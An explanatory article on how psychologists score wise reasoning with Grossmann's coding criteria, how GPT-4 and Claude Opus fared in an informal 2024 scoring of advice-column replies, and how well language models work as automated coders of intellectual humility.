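# How language models score on wise-reasoning criteria, and what the scores show

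## How psychologists score wise reasoning in people

In psychology, wise reasoning means thinking about a hard social problem in ways that researchers count as wise, such as admitting the limits of one's knowledge and weighing other people's viewpoints. To measure it, researchers give people a story about a conflict, ask them what will happen next, and have trained coders score the answers against a short list of criteria. The coders work only from a transcript, so they can score text from a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) in the same way. The only direct test known so far is an informal one from 2024, which scored GPT-4 and Claude Opus this way. Other studies of models offer indirect evidence. Psychologists built the method for people, so interpreting any of this evidence requires knowing what the scores mean for people.

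### The shared core of wisdom theories

The idea that wisdom includes knowing how little one knows goes back at least to Plato's portrait of Socrates, but psychologists began to study wisdom empirically only in recent decades. Their theories differ in emphasis. The Berlin Wisdom Model treats wisdom as expertise in important and difficult life matters. The MORE Model focuses on the psychological resources people build up to cope with life's challenges, such as the ability to manage uncertainty. Balance Theory focuses on weighing one's own interests, other people's and society's over the short and long term, for the common good.

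Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026) that these theories overlap more than they seem to. They find the same cluster of skills across the theories: sensitivity to context, intellectual humility (recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and that one may be wrong), balancing interests and integrating perspectives. They call this cluster perspectival metacognition, which means the skills for monitoring and steering one's own thinking (metacognition) while coordinating several viewpoints on one situation.

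Their case for putting these metacognitive skills at the centre starts from the kind of problem that calls for wisdom. When siblings fight over money, for example, no formula gives the right answer, because the values at stake don't fit on one scale and nobody can list the possible outcomes with their probabilities. People fall back on rules of thumb, but these can conflict, as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do. So a person also needs to notice which facts are missing, choose between conflicting rules, and catch a plan that makes no sense. Checking a sum is metacognition too, but a sum has a correct answer, whereas in a family quarrel the most one can hope for is a clear view of the situation from several sides.

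This consensus comes partly from comparing the theories and partly from surveying wisdom researchers, so it is evidence of what theorists agree on. Whether people with these skills handle their lives better is a separate empirical question.

### The criteria

In his doctoral thesis, *Getting Wisdom* (2012), Grossmann turned ideas of this kind into a coding scheme, a set of written rules that coders use to score free-text answers. The thesis describes in detail the studies behind two journal papers, *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010) and *A route to well-being* (2013). The scheme has six criteria: taking the perspective of the people involved, recognizing that things are likely to change, seeing more than one way the conflict might unfold, recognizing uncertainty and the limits of one's knowledge, searching for a compromise, and expecting the conflict to be resolved.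 A later questionnaire merges the two criteria about the future into one, recognition of change, and adds a criterion for taking an outsider's viewpoint.

In this invented example, two brothers, Dan and Mark, have inherited their mother's house. Dan lives in it and wants to stay, Mark wants to sell, and they have stopped speaking. An interviewer asks people how the story will go on. The replies below, also invented, illustrate the criteria.

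| Criterion | What it means | Would earn points | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and that one may be wrong | "I've only heard Mark's side, and I don't know what their mother promised Dan." | "Dan is a freeloader. Anyone can see that." |
| Recognition of change | Seeing that the situation may develop in several ways | "They might sell next year, or Dan might buy Mark out. It could look different once they've grieved." | "They'll never speak again. People don't change." |
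| Perspective-taking | Considering how things look to the others involved | "To Dan it's home. Mark has a mortgage and sees his money sitting there." | "Mark should phone a lawyer on Monday." |
| Search for compromise | Looking for an outcome that meets the interests of more than one side | "Dan could stay two more years and pay rent on Mark's half." | "One of them has to win, and it ought to be Mark." |
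| Conflict resolution | Expecting or seeking an end to the conflict | "I think they'll settle it, probably when an aunt gets them in one room." | "It'll just drag on." |
| Outsider's view | Looking at events as an uninvolved person would | "A neighbour would see two grieving men arguing about a house." | "If he were my brother I'd be furious." |

A person can predict a resolution that involves no compromise, as in "Mark will get a court order and that will be the end of it."

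The thesis quotes some real answers to a story about immigration to Tajikistan. In one that scored high on humility, the speaker began by admitting they didn't know, then said they knew little about the Tajiks and their national pride. A low-scoring speaker said that people who can't speak the language should stay at home or get out. But the points come from markers, meaning particular phrases or moves in an answer, and anyone can learn to use a marker such as "I don't know".

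### From the story to the score

Grossmann contacted 1,366 households in Washtenaw County, Michigan, which contains both a university town and a largely working-class city. The sample was 247 adults aged 25 and over, who each received $70 for a two-hour session. They read three made-up newspaper articles about conflicts between equally strong groups over immigration in Tajikistan, oil in the Pacific state of Chuuk, and politics in Djibouti. After each article, an interviewer asked what they thought would happen, whether there was anything else, and why they thought so.

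Within a year, most of them came back to discuss three real letters to the advice column "Dear Abby". The letters, of 145–180 words each, described conflicts between siblings, friends and spouses. This time the interviewer also asked what should be done. The letters were deliberately detailed because Grossmann thought the one-line prompts in earlier studies in the Berlin tradition gave people too little context to reason about. One such prompt described a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away.

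The researchers transcribed the recordings and removed information about age. Two coders, who did not know the hypothesis or the speakers' age, gender or social class, practised on sample material until their scores were nearly the same (a correlation above .9). They then scored each answer on every criterion from 1 ("not at all") to 3 ("a great deal") and settled their disagreements by discussion. Grossmann averaged each person's scores over the three stories and then over the six criteria to get a single score.

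The thesis gives raw averages for participants with postgraduate education, all well below the scale's midpoint of 2. Academics averaged 1.65 on the group conflicts and 1.67 on the letters, and other postgraduates averaged 1.72 and 1.57. For the comparison of countries, *Aging and Wisdom* (Grossmann, Karasawa and Izumi, 2012) instead used standardized scores, with the average set at 50 and the standard deviation at 10. A score of 60 is therefore one standard deviation above the participants' average, but it does not show how many points the answers earned. Because the only raw averages come from a highly educated subgroup, there is no general human norm, such as 1.6 out of 3, to compare a model's score with.

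Two properties of the scores matter for any comparison. First, longer answers tend to score higher. The correlation between length and overall score was .33 for the group conflicts, and Grossmann and colleagues had to remove the effect of length statistically before they compared countries. Second, a person's scores on different stories agree only weakly, with average correlations between .10 and .40 depending on the criterion and the type of conflict, so one answer to one letter is a poor guide to how wisely somebody reasons in general.

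### What human scores go with

The main finding was that older people in Michigan scored much higher on the group conflicts (a standardized coefficient of .51) and somewhat higher on the letters (.21). The top fifth of scorers had an average age of 65, compared with 45 for everyone else. Older participants scored higher even though they did worse on tests of mental speed. The study compared people of different ages and did not follow them as they grew older, so the results could also reflect differences between generations.

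Grossmann and colleagues compared 225 Americans with 186 people from the Tokyo area and found no relation between age and wise-reasoning scores in Japan. Young and middle-aged Japanese scored higher than Americans of the same age. Older Japanese scored higher than older Americans on personal conflicts but lower on group conflicts.

The pattern reversed for conflict resolution, which Americans of all ages mentioned more often than the Japanese did. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that an explicit focus on resolving conflicts may not be a universal feature of wise reasoning. They add that a resolution is wise because of the reasoning behind it, and that wisdom may sometimes call for accepting a conflict, as when a leader backs an unpopular reform. This is a concession, because the coding scheme gives points for predicting a settlement but not for predicting a justified fight.

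Results on social class are less settled. Brienza and Grossmann (2017), in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, surveyed 2,145 Americans online about conflicts from their own lives. People with more income and education reported less wise reasoning, and so did people in better-off states (a correlation of −.39 across states). That survey relied on self-report. For coded answers they went back to the Michigan interviews, where people who had not attended college scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on the letters than the rest. (The abstract gives the size of this sample as 299, but the methods section counts 199 people who completed both sets of measures.)

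The result from the coded answers is fragile. It is only just statistically significant (p = .044), did not appear for group conflicts, and comes from an analysis that adjusts for cognitive ability. Without that adjustment, Grossmann and colleagues had found a small correlation in the opposite direction in interviews from the same county, with more educated people scoring slightly higher on personal conflicts (r = .16). The unadjusted scores therefore don't show that less educated people reason more wisely. Perhaps education helps people reason wisely through the knowledge it brings and hinders them in some other way.

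The thesis also relates wise-reasoning scores to well-being. High scorers brooded less, felt less negative emotion in daily life, had better relationships and were somewhat more satisfied with life. The standardized coefficients ran from .17 for life satisfaction to .33 for brooding. High scorers did not report more positive emotion. Intelligence test scores were almost unrelated to any of these outcomes, which is the contrast in the title of *A route to well-being*. Wise reasoning and intelligence still overlap somewhat, since people with larger vocabularies scored higher on wise reasoning (.25). More agreeable people also scored higher (.27).

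Not all measures of wisdom correlate with well-being. *Looking Beyond Linear* describes an interview measure by Mickler and Staudinger in which people talk about their strengths and weaknesses as a friend. Scores on it had zero correlation with well-being, so we can't say that wisdom in general goes with a happier life. Where other measures do correlate with well-being, the correlations don't show which causes which.

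All the American coded scores described so far, on age, culture, class and well-being, come from the same interviews, conducted in one county between 2007 and 2009. The four papers are therefore closer to four analyses of one dataset than to four independent confirmations.

### Other people's problems and one's own

People tend to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. Psychologists call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who was famous for judging other people's disputes but managed his own household badly. *Aging and wisdom: age-related changes in economic and social decision making* reports that Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross found this gap in both younger and older Americans. They found no advantage for older people when the conflict was personal, which suggests that the age effect in the Michigan interviews may not apply to people's own problems.

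The usual explanation is that psychological distance makes it easier to see the whole of someone else's quarrel. Grossmann tested this idea by creating distance artificially. In one experiment, 57 University of Michigan students and recent graduates without a job talked about how the recession would affect their careers. Some were told to imagine events unfolding before their own eyes, and others to imagine them as a distant observer would. The distanced group more often acknowledged the limits of their knowledge and more often expected things to change. In a second experiment, three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, 54 students with strong political views imagined the next four years under the candidate they opposed. Some did so as an American living in the United States and others as an Icelander living in Iceland. Those who took the Icelander's perspective scored higher on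 the same two criteria.

The samples were small, but the effect appeared both times, and a sentence or two of instruction was enough to produce it. A wise-reasoning score therefore depends on how the researcher frames the task as well as on who is answering. An advice-column letter always presents somebody else's problem, which people find easier to reason about wisely than their own.

The gap may also vary with culture. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, asked 230 Chinese and 239 American participants to think about either a conflict of their own or a close friend's. The advantage for the friend's conflict looked larger among the Americans, though the researchers call the difference only "descriptively more apparent". They suggest that a close friend's troubles may feel less distant in a culture where people include those close to them in their sense of self.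 Their participants also rated reasoning strategies on a questionnaire, so researchers did not code any answers.

### The questionnaire version

That questionnaire is the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which Justin Brienza and colleagues developed with data from 4,463 people. Coding interviews is slow and expensive, and on ordinary wisdom questionnaires, a person who claims to be very aware of their own limits may lack self-insight. The scale's developers tried to avoid this problem by asking about a particular event. Participants recall a recent conflict, reconstruct when and where it happened and who was there, and then respond to 21 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. In the standard version, they rate how far they did what each statement describes. *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* gives "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation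 might be incorrect" as an item on humility.

The scale is internally consistent (a reliability coefficient above .90). Cheng and colleagues report that its stability is moderate, with a correlation of .48 between answers two years apart, and that it correlates only weakly with other measures of wisdom (.19 to .39). Researchers use the scale in more than one way. In *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, participants rated how useful each strategy would be for resolving their conflict, and the average was 3.61 out of 5. Rating a strategy as useful is different from having used it, so two averages from the same 21 items may not be comparable, and neither is comparable to a coded score of 1.6 out of 3.

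Only the method of coding answers carries over directly to language models. A coder can apply the same scheme to a model's reply to a "Dear Abby" letter. But a model has no recent argument with a colleague to recall, and its ratings on the 21 items would describe reasoning without providing any to score.

In defence of the questionnaire, Brienza, Kung and Chao (2021) argue in *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* that observers' scores may measure behaviour well but are limited as evidence about the psychological process behind it, and that observers can be biased. The point applies here too, since a coder sees what someone said but has to infer how they got there. With people, we usually make that inference without much worry.

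### Do the scores measure wisdom?

For the most direct check on the coding scheme, Grossmann recruited 141 members of a research network on wisdom, most of them academics, with some executives and consultants. Each expert read four answers to one story and ranked them by wisdom. Two of the answers came from people who had scored one standard deviation above the average for that story, and two from people who had scored one standard deviation below. The experts ranked the high scorers' answers as wiser for five of the six stories. Their rankings showed no significant difference for the sixth, a letter about a married couple.

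This is decent evidence that the scheme picks out answers that informed readers find wise. But the experts judged only the texts and knew nothing about how the speakers lived. As wisdom researchers, they may also share the assumptions behind the criteria.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that most models of wisdom treat concern for others and for the common good as central, alongside the metacognitive skills, but none of the six criteria requires it. A competent con artist, for example, sees things from the victim's side, expects the situation to change and knows what he doesn't know. Brienza and colleagues themselves note that people can take another's perspective for selfish or malicious ends.

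Their own data suggest that in practice the skills and some goodwill tend to go together. Among 298 Hong Kong Chinese in 2015, a time of protests over visitors from mainland China, those who scored higher on the questionnaire felt more warmly towards mainland Chinese than lower scorers did, and about the same towards their own group. Christian and LGBTQ participants in Canada showed the same pattern in their feelings towards each other. These are only correlations between self-reports. They make it more likely that a person who reasons in these ways also means well, but they are no reason to assume the same of text from a source other than a person.

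Acting wisely is a further step beyond reasoning wisely, and Grossmann leaves the link between them to future research. His thesis comes closest to measuring action at the end of the election experiment, when students could leave an email address to join a bipartisan discussion group. Eight of the 25 who had imagined themselves as Icelanders signed up, compared with three of the other 29, a difference just short of significance (p = .059). Students whose answers had scored higher were more likely to sign up, but nobody checked whether those who signed up attended.

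## GPT-4 and Claude Opus scored on advice-column letters

The only direct test of language models on these criteria was inspired by an IQ test. In 2023 the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT questions from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most common IQ test. ChatGPT scored 155, higher than 99.9% of people who take the test. The science writer David Robson, who was working on a BBC series about AI and the human mind, asked Igor Grossmann whether he could measure a chatbot's wise reasoning in a similar way, and Grossmann agreed to try. Robson, who describes the results in *Dear AI* (2024), had expected the chatbots to fail and was surprised by their replies.

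Grossmann wrote prompts based on "Dear Abby" letters and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus. Three research assistants, Peter Diep, Molly Matthews and Lukas Salib, then scored the replies on five criteria: intellectual humility, recognition of change, perspective-taking, search for compromise and conflict resolution. Both companies have replaced these models several times since, so the scores don't show how a current chatbot would do.

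Wise-reasoning scores are also less like IQ scores than they seem, because they have no reference sample. A Wechsler result becomes an IQ only by comparison with such a sample, in which the average is 100 and about one person in ten scores above 120.

### A quarrel about bedtime

Robson opens his article with three dilemmas from letters that people in Michigan discussed in Grossmann's interviews. In one, a woman orders a headstone for her parents and then expects her two brothers to pay their share. In another, a wife wants a friend of the couple to be angry with her husband whenever she is. The article quotes only one model reply, GPT-4's response to the third letter, and does not quote Claude Opus.

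The third letter, from August 2004, appears in full in the coding manual for the human studies, Grossmann's *Wise reasoning* (2012). A newly married woman writes that her husband tells her every night when it's time for bed, anywhere between 9:30 and 11:30. He gets upset if she wants to finish her book or if she is ready before he is. He says married people should go to bed together, but it is always on his timetable. She asks how they can deal with this without becoming angry and resentful.

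GPT-4 called this a common problem that often takes open conversation, and even outside help, to solve. It wrote that the partners can live together happily if they communicate well and respect each other's needs, but otherwise face more conflict and perhaps long-term harm to the relationship. It then advised that the husband has to understand that his wife has a say, and that "his controlling behaviour is not healthy". It said the couple should look for a compromise, such as a bedtime that suits both or an agreement to go to bed at different times, and could see a counsellor if talking doesn't work.

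The assistants gave this reply 2 out of 3 points each for change, compromise and conflict resolution, and 0 each for humility and perspective-taking. That adds up to 6 out of 15, although Robson reports only the separate scores.

### Where the points probably came from

The article doesn't show which sentences earned which points, but Grossmann's manual allows a reasonable guess. It contains rules for scoring answers to this same letter and examples of what people in Michigan said about it.

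The 2 for change fits the manual's rules, which give the middle score for predicting some change, even a change for the worse. One person who discussed a newspaper story earned it by expecting "more active conflict" later on. GPT-4 described one future in which the couple get along and another in which things go wrong, without committing to either.

The scores for compromise and resolution look low by the same rules. An answer that explicitly mentions compromise gets full marks, and so does a prediction that the couple will *not* compromise, because the speaker has at least thought of the idea. GPT-4 used the word and described two possible compromises. For resolution, an answer gets full marks if it predicts an end to the conflict, including divorce, or clearly indicates that ending it is important. GPT-4 called it "crucial" that the couple address the issue. The assistants may have used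 stricter rules than the manual's, or they may have felt that a reply that leaves the outcome open didn't deserve the top score.

The difference between a 2 and a 3 doesn't mean much. Grossmann concedes that coders can find it hard to tell "some" use of a way of reasoning from "high" use, and his own examples show the difficulty. His manual lists Participant 212 under partial compromise for saying only that the couple will "figure something out". But a few pages earlier, it quotes more of the same person's answer, in which the couple compromise and learn to accept each other's bedtimes.

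GPT-4's reply scored 0 for humility because of the kind of uncertainty it expressed. It said that the outcome "depends" on what the couple would do, but it never mentioned that it had heard only one side of the story, from a single short letter, and it called the husband controlling on his wife's word alone. Participant 124 said there was "not enough history to tell" how things would turn out, then described two possible paths anyway, and the manual uses that answer as an example of complete recognition of the limits of one's knowledge. Participant 180 made several guesses but kept remarking that the wife "doesn't say" what she wants, which earned partial credit. Participant 211, whose account of what happened next was "They got divorced," received the lowest score.

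GPT-4's answer was less certain than participant 211's. The score of 0 is defensible, but a more lenient coder could reasonably have given it a 1. One of the manual's examples of an uncertain answer is a forecast about immigration in which the speaker repeatedly says things like "it could be different" and "it could go the other way" but never says outright that they lack information.

On perspective-taking, GPT-4 told the husband what he needed to understand but did not discuss why going to bed together might matter to him. Participant 49 touched on his perspective by suggesting that the wife might have to consider that it "is a priority for him".

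But people had an extra way to earn these points, because the manual also counts a kind of perspective-taking that comes much more naturally to them than to a chatbot. Its examples of high scorers on this letter include someone who speaks in the first person as one of the spouses, and a woman who says what she would do if her own husband wanted to go to bed while she was busy. The coders treated this as putting oneself into the story. A chatbot has no husband to talk about, and most readers would fault it for inventing one. It can still imagine the spouses' thoughts, so this doesn't excuse the 0.

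### Two sentences worth four points

To see how much the total depends on a few phrases, suppose that GPT-4's reply had contained two more sentences. Both are invented, as are the scores that go with them, and nobody has put this version in front of a coder:

"I've only heard your side, so I can't be sure how your husband would describe these evenings. He may feel that going to bed together keeps a couple close, and that you read to avoid him."

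The first sentence states that the information is one-sided, and the second gives the husband's view. If each raised the score on its criterion from 0 to 2, the total would rise from 6 to 10.

| Criterion | Actual score | What in GPT-4's reply probably mattered | Illustrative score with the added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of change | 2 | Describes a good and a bad future | 2 |
| Search for compromise | 2 | Suggests a shared bedtime or separate ones | 2 |
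| Conflict resolution | 2 | Urges the couple to deal with the problem | 2 |
| Intellectual humility | 0 | Judges the husband on one side's account | 2 |
| Perspective-taking | 0 | Leaves out the husband's reasons | 2 |
| Total out of 15 | 6 | | 10 |

A score of 2 for each is a cautious guess. Under Grossmann's rules, someone who says they don't have enough information can get full marks for humility even if they then make a prediction, so a generous coder might raise the total to 11.

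The score has gone up by two-thirds, but the advice is the same. The reply still tells the couple to talk, look for a compromise and consider counselling, and it still calls the husband's behaviour controlling.

The new sentences arguably do improve the reply. A wife who reads that her husband may feel avoided might start the conversation differently, and a reminder that the chatbot has heard only her side might stop her from showing him its verdict as proof that she is right. This is presumably why the criteria reward such sentences. But the example shows that two sentences can make a difference of four points, and a model might include them on one attempt and leave them out on the next. A user could also get them by adding a line to the prompt. GPT-4's 0 for humility is therefore weak evidence about whether it could take its own ignorance into account, and a 2 would have been too.

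### A different points scale

The chatbots' scores and the Michigan scores are on different scales. The human studies used a 1-to-3 scale, but the 2024 scores run from 0 to 3, so the assistants either used a new scale or adapted the old one.

Robson's list also leaves out one of the manual's six criteria, flexibility, which mostly concerns how many outcomes a person can see. It may have been merged with recognition of change, as it was in the later questionnaire. GPT-4 would probably have got a middling score for flexibility. Answers that give two opposite outcomes, one good and one bad, count as "somewhat flexible", while full marks usually require a third possibility. Participant 1 started with two choices and then added a third, in which the wife reads in bed while her husband sleeps.

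These differences affect any comparison of GPT-4 with the human averages. Its five scores average 1.2 before any conversion. If a 0 on the new scale means the same as a 1 on the old one ("not at all") and a 2 means the same on both, the average becomes 1.6. Stretching the old scale evenly over the new one, so that a new 0 corresponds to an old 1 and a 3 to a 3, gives 1.8. The highly educated people in the Michigan sample averaged about 1.6 on the letters. Whether GPT-4 did much worse than they did, about as well, or slightly better therefore depends on the conversion, and nobody has specified one.

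The first figure is the least sensible of the three because it treats 0 as a score a person could also have received. Choosing between the other two is mostly guesswork. With the two invented sentences added, the same three methods give 2.0, 2.0 and 2.33, all above the human average. Adding those sentences therefore changes the score more than switching between the two sensible conversions does. These scores are for one reply to one letter, whereas the human figure is an average over three letters and many people.

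### How Grossmann read the results

Robson writes that the pattern in the bedtime reply was "fairly typical" of both models across all the questions, and that they performed about as well as people. Grossmann was more favourable, and thought the systems could be seen as doing better than humans on a range of criteria, "except for intellectual humility".

These statements are hard to reconcile. The bedtime reply scored 0 for both perspective-taking and humility. If that was typical, the models can't have beaten people on perspective-taking, because 0 is the lowest score, and Grossmann would probably have named it as a second exception. Maybe people also do badly on perspective-taking when they discuss these letters, so a 0 didn't stand out. Maybe the models did better on it in replies the article doesn't quote. Or "fairly typical" may refer only to the overall pattern of decent scores for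 change, compromise and resolution and a poor one for humility. Choosing between these explanations would require the other scores.

The low score for humility is the only finding that the example, Robson's summary and Grossmann's remark all support. It is also plausible, given how GPT-4 wrote about a husband described in a single letter. The claim that the models did better than people on other criteria has much weaker support, because the article gives no human scores and the one reply it quotes received middling marks at best.

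Grossmann asked readers to be careful with the analysis. He had worked to a journalist's deadline, and he called it "quick and dirty" and said it lacked the rigour a scientific paper would need. He also distinguished between showing something that resembles wise reasoning and actually using wise reasoning. He was more interested in what such systems might do for people, such as playing devil's advocate and pushing someone to consider a view they would rather ignore.

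### What is missing

The most basic gap is that Robson does not say how many replies were scored. If each model answered each of the three letters once, the whole test consisted of six short texts. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so it would help to have several replies from each model to each letter, with the average and spread of the scores, as well as the exact prompts.

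Robson acknowledges that firm conclusions would require more trials in which people and chatbots answer the same prompts. The people in Michigan answered under unusual conditions. According to the interview script in the manual, the interviewer told them that the researchers had contacted the letter-writers, knew how each story had ended, and would compare the answers with the facts. Interviewers had instructions to be "very convincing" if anyone asked about this. They then asked four questions about each letter, one at a time: how the story developed, why, what the final outcome was, and what should be done.

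A person in that position has good reason to talk about the limits of their knowledge, because they believe that a right answer exists and that they haven't been given enough information to work it out. Each new question is another chance to say so. Participant 138 said "I don't know" in reply to two questions in a row. GPT-4's reply includes the phrase "final outcome of this conflict", which nearly matches the wording of the third interview question, so Grossmann probably kept at least some of the original wording. If he left out the story about real outcomes, or put all the questions in a single message, part of the gap in humility may have come from the way he asked. This is speculation, but an experimenter could test it in an afternoon by giving a model the full script, one question at a time.

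The article also doesn't report whether the assistants knew that a chatbot had written the replies. The coders in Brienza and Grossmann's study had no such details about the speakers. An assistant who knows that the author is a machine may be reluctant to credit it with humility, or may be so impressed by its fluency that they give it higher scores on the other criteria. Grossmann's manual includes a precaution against a milder form of this problem, in which a coder's opinion of an answer on one criterion influences the scores on the rest. It reverses the scale for some criteria, so that a 1 is sometimes the best score and sometimes the worst. The 2024 article doesn't mention a similar precaution.

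The article also does not report how far the three assistants agreed. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Grossmann recommends a kappa of at least .65 and warns that new coders will probably fall short of it at first. He suggests that they practise on 40 to 50 stories in batches of ten and discuss their disagreements after each batch, which takes about 15 hours over one or two months. The assistants may have had this training, since they worked for the person who designed the scheme. But they were applying the scheme to an unfamiliar kind of text on what seems to be a different scale, so earlier agreement on human interviews would not show that they agreed here.

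Grossmann notes that the coding guide grew out of themes in American participants' answers, and that other groups may call for other criteria. He advises researchers to work closely with their coders at the start and to add criteria where the answers suggest them. He was thinking of other cultures, but the recommendation applies equally to chatbots. The manual's examples are transcripts of people thinking aloud, who hesitate, contradict themselves and bring in their own marriages, whereas GPT-4 produced tidy paragraphs of advice. Rules that separate thoughtful speakers from careless ones in those transcripts may not separate thoughtful answers from careless ones in GPT-4's text.

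### Since 2024

No later study appears to have used coders to score model-written answers on these criteria, although a small one in a psychology journal or an online archive could easily have been missed. Two years after the test, Grossmann's university, the University of Waterloo, still described measuring AI wisdom as a plan. Its *How to make wise AI systems* (2026) announces the paper by Johnson and colleagues, including Grossmann, and lists suggested benchmarks for AI wisdom among the proposals.

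The closest thing to a follow-up is a game that Grossmann's podcast, On Wisdom, ran in 2025. It presented answers from experts, ordinary people and an AI, and invited listeners to vote for the wisest and guess which one came from the machine. Grossmann was surprised at how insightful the ordinary people were compared with the experts. The hosts revealed the result of the poll in *Episode 67*. Such a vote measures which answer sounds wisest to an audience, and listeners can decide that without considering humility, compromise or any other criterion separately. The vote also reflects anything else that makes an answer attractive, such as warmth or good phrasing, which a coding scheme at least tries to exclude.

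## Language models as scorers of wise reasoning

Three research assistants scored the chatbot replies in the 2024 test by hand. A thorough comparison would need many more replies. If twenty models each answered fifty letters ten times, they would produce 10,000 replies, which would need 50,000 scores on five criteria. Few psychology labs could pay people to do that, so the scorer in a large study will probably be another language model. How far to trust that scorer is a separate question from how wise the replies are, and the evidence on it is indirect because the known tests of language models as scorers on these criteria all use text that people wrote.

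### The workplace-conflict study

In the main test, reported in *Shadows of wisdom*, Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) had language models classify narratives in which 347 Canadian and American adults reflected on a conflict at work. The models classified the narratives for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and search for compromise, and the researchers compared the results with those of expert human coders.

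The researchers had GPT-4 code the texts using either a zero-shot prompt, which only explained the task, or a few-shot prompt, which also included some examples that were already coded. They also tried a classifier they call RoB-ELoC. It uses RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model with extra training in recognizing emotions, to turn a text into a list of numbers. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then uses the numbers to predict whether the text meets the criterion. The regression has to be trained on texts that people have already coded, whereas GPT-4 can work from a description.

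The models agreed with the human coders more than 80% of the time. Their F1 scores were above .85, and the median kappa for the best models was .80 (both explained below). Few-shot GPT-4 and RoB-ELoC did best but were somewhat weaker at scoring intellectual humility. This is unfortunate because a low score for humility is the best-supported finding of the 2024 test and the one most worth checking in a larger study.

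The University of Waterloo's *AI Coder*, a web tool that runs on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, lets researchers code text for wise reasoning without writing any software. It marks features such as limits of knowledge, perspective-taking and willingness to compromise as present or absent. For limits of knowledge, its sample sentence for "present" is "I wonder if there's something more going on than what I've been told," and its sample for "absent" is "I'm sure I understand the whole situation perfectly."

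Real answers are rarely so clear. GPT-4's bedtime reply expressed uncertainty about the outcome but not about the husband, and a coder that marks only "present" or "absent" would have to pick one. Such a coder also can't distinguish a 2 from a 3, so its results would not be on the same scale as the 2024 scores.

### What the agreement figures mean

F1 combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the texts marked "present" by the model that the human coder also marked "present". Recall is the share of the human coder's "present" texts that the model found. The formula is

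F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result is 1 when the model finds all of those texts and no others. F1 takes no account of texts that both coders marked "absent".

Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two coders would agree if each assigned verdicts at random, but at their usual rates. Suppose each coder finds a marker in 70% of texts. By chance, both would say "present" for 49% of texts (.7 × .7) and "absent" for 9% (.3 × .3), so they would agree on 58%. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (.85 − .58) / (1 − .58), or about .64.

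If each coder instead finds the marker in 95% of texts, chance agreement rises to 90.5%. If the coders then agree on 93% of texts, kappa is only (.93 − .905) / (1 − .905), or about .26. The table shows both cases for 200 invented texts, along with a useless coder that marks every text "present".

| | Marker in 70% of texts | Marker in 95% of texts | Model always says "present" |
|---|---|---|---|
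| Both say "present" | 125 | 183 | 190 |
| Both say "absent" | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| They disagree | 30 | 14 | 10 |
| Agreement | 85% | 93% | 95% |
| F1 | .89 | .96 | .97 |
| Kappa | .64 | .26 | 0 |

Agreement and F1 both improve from left to right, while the model gets worse at distinguishing texts that have the marker from texts that don't. In the middle column, the human coder found ten texts without the marker, and the model identified three of them.

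By this standard, a median kappa of .80 is good. It requires 90% agreement on a criterion that half the texts meet, and it is well above the .65 that Grossmann recommends for human coders. But it was measured on narratives written by people, who differ a lot in what they say about a quarrel at work.

Chatbots may differ much less. If nearly every reply to an advice-column letter recommends some compromise, almost all the information is in the few that don't, and a coder can agree with a human 93% of the time while missing most of those. Whether these errors matter depends on what a researcher wants to know. In the middle column, both coders find the marker in 95% of the texts, so the average is right, but the same coder would be a poor guide to which letters a model handles badly.

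With only ten texts on one side, a few mistakes are enough to cause a low kappa, so a low kappa doesn't prove that the coder is careless. But it does mean nobody has shown that the coder codes well. One remedy is to include more answers without the marker, for instance by asking a model for one-sided advice, and check whether the coder notices that the marker is missing.

### Harder tests on intellectual humility

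Two studies of Reddit comments are less favourable to models as coders of humility. In *The Computational Anatomy of Humility* (Guo, Potnis and colleagues, 2024), two trained annotators read 350 discussion threads from religious forums, looking for signs of intellectual humility and its opposite, intellectual arrogance. The annotators themselves found this difficult, and their kappa fell from .62 on the first batch, which they discussed as they coded, to .35 on the next, which they coded independently. Agreement recovered after they discussed their disagreements and revised the codebook, and the final codes had an overall kappa of .67.

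GPT-4 Turbo then classified the comments as humble, arrogant or neutral. Its average F1 across the three groups was .70, above a naive baseline of .32 but below the researchers' estimate of .83 for a human. More elaborate prompts, including ones that told the model to reason step by step, made little difference.

In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the codebook for political forums and used a newer model, GPT-4.1. The model's F1 score was .66 for humble posts, and its average across groups, weighted by group size, was .74. It labelled about 40% of the humble posts as neutral.

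These F1 scores are much lower than the .85 for workplace narratives, but part of the gap may be because a high F1 is easier to get when a feature is common. Only 75 of the 359 political posts were humble, so a coder that called every post humble would get an F1 of .35, compared with .97 in the last column of the table. The texts also differ, since a Reddit comment can be a single sarcastic line, whereas the workplace narratives came from people researchers had asked to reflect.

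The studies also differ on whether examples in the prompt help. GPT-4 prompted with a few examples was one of the two best coders in the workplace study, but D'Alonzo and colleagues left examples out because they noticed that the model relied too heavily on particular features of them. A prompt that works for one kind of text may therefore not work for another.

Some of the difficulty probably lies in the concept itself. The human coders in the political study averaged a kappa of only .63, and .38 on respectful engagement with other perspectives. They agreed perfectly on whether a post recognized the limits of the writer's knowledge, but only eight posts did. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between models and people closely tracks agreement among people. A model's mediocre score on humility may therefore be partly due to people applying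 the criterion inconsistently.

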